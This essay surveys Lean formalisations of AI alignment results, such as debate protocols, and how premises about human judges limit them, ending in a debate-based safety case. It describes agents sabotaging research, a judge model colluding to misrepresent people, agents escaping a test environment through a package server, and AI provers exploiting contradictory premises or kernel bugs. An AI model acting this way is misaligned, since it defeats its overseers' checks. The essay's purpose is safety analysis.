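The clearest example of a machine-checked alignment theorem with a human in it is the Lean version of doubly-efficient debate, which Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced to other Lean users. He described the result as fairly simple and the original paper as "just a baby step". In the code, a computation can do three things:

- stop and return a result;
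- draw a random value and continue;
- send a string of bits to an oracle and continue on one of two branches, depending on whether the answer is yes or no.

In the contract example, the oracle would be the lawyer, and the bits would encode a clause. The oracle's type in the code specifies only that it takes bits and returns yes or no with some probability. Nothing in the code determines which answers the lawyer gives. The computation can obtain them only by querying the oracle, so the queries can be counted. The theorem holds for every oracle that meets its conditions, and Lean checks that the proof uses no other fact about the lawyer.

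The final theorem matches the paper's main result. If M satisfies the Lipschitz condition, the honest debater (Alice if M's answer is yes, Bob if it is no) wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent. Irving has said that all that matters is that this probability is above 1/2.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description that accompanies the code, lists the differences from the paper. The Lean version proves that the protocol gives the right verdict, and it counts only queries to the oracle. That count is enough to measure the lawyer's workload, but the claim that an honest debater needs little other computing time still depends on the paper's own proof, which no software has checked.

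The Lean version also changes the Lipschitz condition. The paper requires the condition to hold for a fixed human H on every input, while the Lean version requires it only for a fixed H and a fixed input. Suppose M approves a contract only if the lawyer passes every clause. For a contract with five clauses, K = 5 is enough, but one with 400 clauses needs K = 400. Under the paper's definition, a procedure that handles both contracts needs K = 400 even when it is reviewing the short one. Under the Lean definition, the theorem applies to the short contract with K = 5. The Lean theorem is slightly stronger because it reaches the same conclusion from a weaker assumption.

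Another difference, visible only in the code, is how each bit is drawn. In the paper, the two debaters jointly produce the random number that determines each bit, and cross-examination stops either of them from rigging it. The Lean protocol draws the bit with the probability that Alice claimed, and a comment describes this as a fixed part of the protocol. The checked proof therefore assumes a fair draw and doesn't cover copies of a debater secretly coordinating their choices.

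The oracle's type also contains the paper's assumptions that the lawyer's replies depend only on the question and are independent of each other. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a lawyer whose replies change as she tires over the afternoon. She violates none of the stated premises, so someone who reads only those would miss this restriction.

### Other theorems in Lean

The later debate theorems and the theorems on assistance games and corrigibility seem to have no published Lean versions. Nayebi, for example, proved his corrigibility theorems in prose. If someone translated them into Lean, the assumption that the human is vigilant would become a premise. Lean could confirm that a vigilant human benefits on average, but not whether any real person is vigilant.

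The closest work is on related subjects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) is about games between programs that can read each other's code. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) models human oversight of AI, but its Lean file covers only the part about order relations, and the inequalities that need real analysis remain in prose. Lean reports that none of the file's seventeen theorems depends on any axioms. The theorems can still rest on assumptions, because Lean's report on axioms leaves out the conditions written into a theorem's own statement. For example, a theorem stating that a contract is sound if the lawyer never errs could receive the same report.

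Two other Lean proofs concern idealised people. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalises the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and presents it as a foundation for AI alignment. The theorem states that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms, they choose as if maximising the average value of some utility function. Many possible preferences satisfy the axioms, but common answers to the Allais paradox violate one of them. Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* contains a proof, partly written by an AI system, of Aumann's theorem, which states that two people with the same prior beliefs can't disagree about the probability of an event if their current opinions are common knowledge between them. Few pairs of real people meet these conditions exactly.

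### True statements about nobody

If every real lawyer sometimes errs, the theorem "for every lawyer who never errs, the protocol is safe" applies to no real lawyer. It can still be true, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it. In the formal statement, "lawyer" means any function from questions to answers, including the one that answers every question correctly.

Premises can also contradict each other, in which case no function satisfies them all. Suppose a researcher combines a theorem about preferences with one about safe advisers, and so assumes both that the lawyer follows the Boltzmann formula with a finite β and that the lawyer never signs a ruinous contract, even when offered one. Published theorems use each of these assumptions separately. But the Boltzmann formula gives every option a positive probability, so no lawyer can satisfy both. Since anything follows from a contradiction,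 Lean would accept a proof that the resulting system is safe and also a proof that it is unsafe.

Such mistakes happen in ordinary mathematics. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an olympiad problem about an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N. To express that N is minimal, an early Lean version of the problem ruled out smaller periods, including 0. But every word repeats after 0 letters, so the premises were contradictory. An AI system could use the contradiction to "prove" the theorem without solving the problem. The kernel had worked correctly, but the problem had been mistranslated into Lean.

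The fault can also lie in a definition. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of formalised algebra problems, lists suspicious patterns that Lean accepts. In one, the file defines the central concept as "True", so every object has the property. If a file defined "safe" this way, every protocol would count as safe with every human, and the theorem itself would look normal.

### Finding a human who fits

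Researchers can rule out contradictory premises by constructing an oracle that satisfies all of them and having Lean check it. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), on self-improving coding agents, lists such examples alongside its Lean theorems. Trying to construct an example of the Boltzmann-rational lawyer who never signs a ruinous contract would soon reveal that the premises contradict each other. For the lawyer who never errs, a function that returns the right answers satisfies the premise. This shows that the premise is consistent, but not that any person comes close to meeting it.

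*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test that takes less work: replace the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and check whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because the premises are contradictory. A statement about the zeros of certain special functions prompted this test. The statement's premises were contradictory even though a translation back into ordinary mathematics had been judged faithful. The test catches proofs that exploit a contradiction but misses those that argue normally from contradictory premises.

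A weaker premise can make the theorem apply to more people. Suppose M shows every clause to the lawyer, and she overlooks a bad clause with probability at most ε. M then approves a bad contract with probability at most ε. Setting ε to 0 gives the theorem about the perfect lawyer, which doesn't apply to someone who errs even once in a million questions. Setting ε to 0.02 might include some real lawyers. The weaker version also tolerates errors in the estimate of ε. If her true rate is 3% instead of 2%, the bound on approving a bad contract rises from 2% to 3%.

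Once the premise contains a number, researchers can test it on people, but the test result stays outside the proof. They can't remove an assumption about lawyers by proving it in Lean, as mathematicians can with results they have assumed. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) at first assumed results from the literature in Lean. An AI agent found wrong claims in two of the sources, and the project then removed such assumptions one at a time by proving the results in Lean.

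### From the symbol H to a person

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) identifies four premises that a machine-checked safety proof depends on but doesn't establish. The checking software must accept only valid proofs, the underlying logic must be consistent, the definitions must express what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model must match the deployed system.

The software sometimes fails. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), a researcher working with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Six days later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) announced a fix for another bug. Exploiting either bug required a malicious program, so they are unlikely to affect an honest proof such as Irving's, but they matter more when an untrusted AI system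 writes the proof. A second, independently written checker helps, although according to the July 28 release notes, one proof could exploit separate bugs in both checkers.

It is harder to ensure that the model matches the system. Kang and Kim give the example of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment through a server for downloading software packages. The tests had treated this server only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests elsewhere. Even a valid proof that the modelled environment was secure would not have prevented the escape.

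The oracle is a model of the lawyer in the same sense. In the theorem, it receives only the clause and returns only a yes or no. A real debate might also influence the lawyer through its tone, its urgency or the ten pages she has just read. Lean can't detect these other influences because nothing in the file connects the symbol H to her.

### The human premise in a safety case

A *safety case* is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe to use for a stated purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It focuses on the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, sends back a document like a research paper, and is then reset. The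 company trains the agent through debate and continues this training while the agent is in use.

The argument has four main claims. The last column of the table lists the parts a proof assistant could check if somebody formalised them.

| Claim | Proposed support | What Lean could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game. | A proof that efficient good players exist, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that the agent isn't avoiding successful strategies | The existence proof |
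| An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases. | A proof that debate nearly reproduces M's answers, and evidence that M's answers are true | The proof about M |
| Its error rate stays below a limit ε during use. | Continued training on its answers and actions | Theorems about such training |
| At that error rate, it can't cause unacceptable harm. | Expert analysis of possible attacks, and a calculation of how many bad actions it could take | The calculation |

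Good human input is part of the second claim. M is an ideal debate that covers every argument and counterargument, with a judge consulted on each line of reasoning. The judge is usually an AI model S that imitates people. Buhl and colleagues therefore need two premises: people's systematic errors are limited, and so are S's systematic departures from people's judgment. These errors can add up, so if people are wrong about 1% of the questions and S differs from them on 2%, S may be wrong about as many as 3%.

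Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates as evidence about human judges. In mathematics, researchers could compare the judges' verdicts with known answers, but judges who are reliable there may be less reliable elsewhere. Where no answers are known, researchers could check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether known biases affect them, but these checks would miss undiscovered biases. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be.

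The premise about S is easier to test, because researchers can ask S and people the same questions and compare their answers. The main worry is that S might deliberately misrepresent people's judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Buhl and colleagues suggest evaluations to show that S can't do this, but they doubt that these will work for the most capable judges.

Random errors are expected to average out during training, so only systematic errors are a concern. The distinction also matters for the final check, in which the company uses a paper only if it passes several separate debates. If a false paper passes because the judge always misreads the same claim, further debates add no protection.

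A wrong premise about people can undermine the whole case. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and effective sabotage requires at least 30 bad ones. With an error rate of 1% and independent errors, the chance of at least 30 bad actions is less than one in a million. If the judges' blind spots let the rate rise to 3%, the chance is about one half. The independence assumption is also optimistic, since an agent that has found a blind spot can use it repeatedly.

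Debate can fail to find the truth even with good judges. A dishonest debater might define a term differently in two parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part at a time wouldn't notice. Buhl and colleagues limit the agent to technical questions without value judgments, where they expect people to be less biased. They also suggest giving judges better tools and letting debaters block questions that people tend to get wrong. They still expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case, and they conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

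### Handing the research to AI systems

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives reasons to doubt that AI systems could quickly close these gaps by doing the missing research. Three of its four authors also worked on the safety case sketch. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. Each round ends with an overall estimate of the probability that the next system isn't *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The paper argues that this estimate could be convincing but badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

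The argument depends on a distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus. The dangerous ones are those on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test shows about a system's behaviour outside the test, or combining the results of many related studies.

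To illustrate the problem of combining evidence, the paper describes ten studies that all indicate a system is safe. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, all ten will be misleading about once in ten million cases. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 10%. The overall estimate can therefore be far too confident even if no individual study contains a mistake.

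Human researchers make such errors too, but according to the paper, those of AI agents are likely to be harder to find. For instance, an agent might reveal to a system that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py", a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Researchers in other sciences eventually correct many of their errors by testing their ideas, as physicists did when they abandoned the aether. In alignment, an overconfident estimate could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

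Debate doesn't obviously solve this. The paper objects that current oversight methods assume a person can judge each small question correctly. But the relevance of an experiment on a small model to a much larger one may remain a matter of judgment, however finely the question is divided. The methods also have no good way to combine probabilities that depend on each other.

The hope that AI theorem provers can take over the formal part is better founded, because proof is a well-defined task. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that AI systems' success rate at proving that existing code meets its specification rose from 68% to 96% in a year, but was 27% when they had to write both the code and the proof in Lean. Kang and Kim report that by October 2026 OpenAI had released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, although the catalogue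 of formalisations gave its review status as unchecked.

This progress helps with one of the problems described in the paper. An AI system trained to impress reviewers may learn to write persuasive arguments with hidden flaws, but persuasiveness doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts a proof. The system could still hide flaws in the theorem's statement, where a convenient definition or a pair of contradictory premises can make a hard theorem easy to prove, but people then have much less to check. *Lean Atlas* (2026) includes a tool that finds the definitions that can affect a theorem's meaning and leaves out everything used only in its proof. For example, a reader of Irving's code needs to read the definitions of probability, oracles and the protocol, but can skip the file of proof details.

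Formal statements could also help readers combine evidence. If two safety theorems both require an error rate below 1% on the same questions, a reader can see that a higher rate would undermine both guarantees. But this works only for premises that appear in the statements. Two theorems that use the same type for the oracle can both assume, through that type, that a lawyer's answer depends only on the question, without having to list this as a premise.

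AI provers would also do little to establish the least formal parts of the safety case. Even a system that could do all the mathematics in the table above would not show that the judges are reliable, that the agent explored every successful strategy, or that the experts thought of every attack.

Someone also has to write the statements to be proved. In *lunatic at large's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer complained that Lean's main library contains almost no game theory, so even an AI system with perfect reasoning would leave them with no framework for checking its proofs on any of their current research questions. An AI system could write the missing definitions, but whether a definition of "human error" fits real errors is a fuzzy question. A system that writes both the definitions and the proofs can also choose definitions that make the proofs easy. It would be safer for people to settle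 the statement, including what it assumes about the human, before the system starts proving it.
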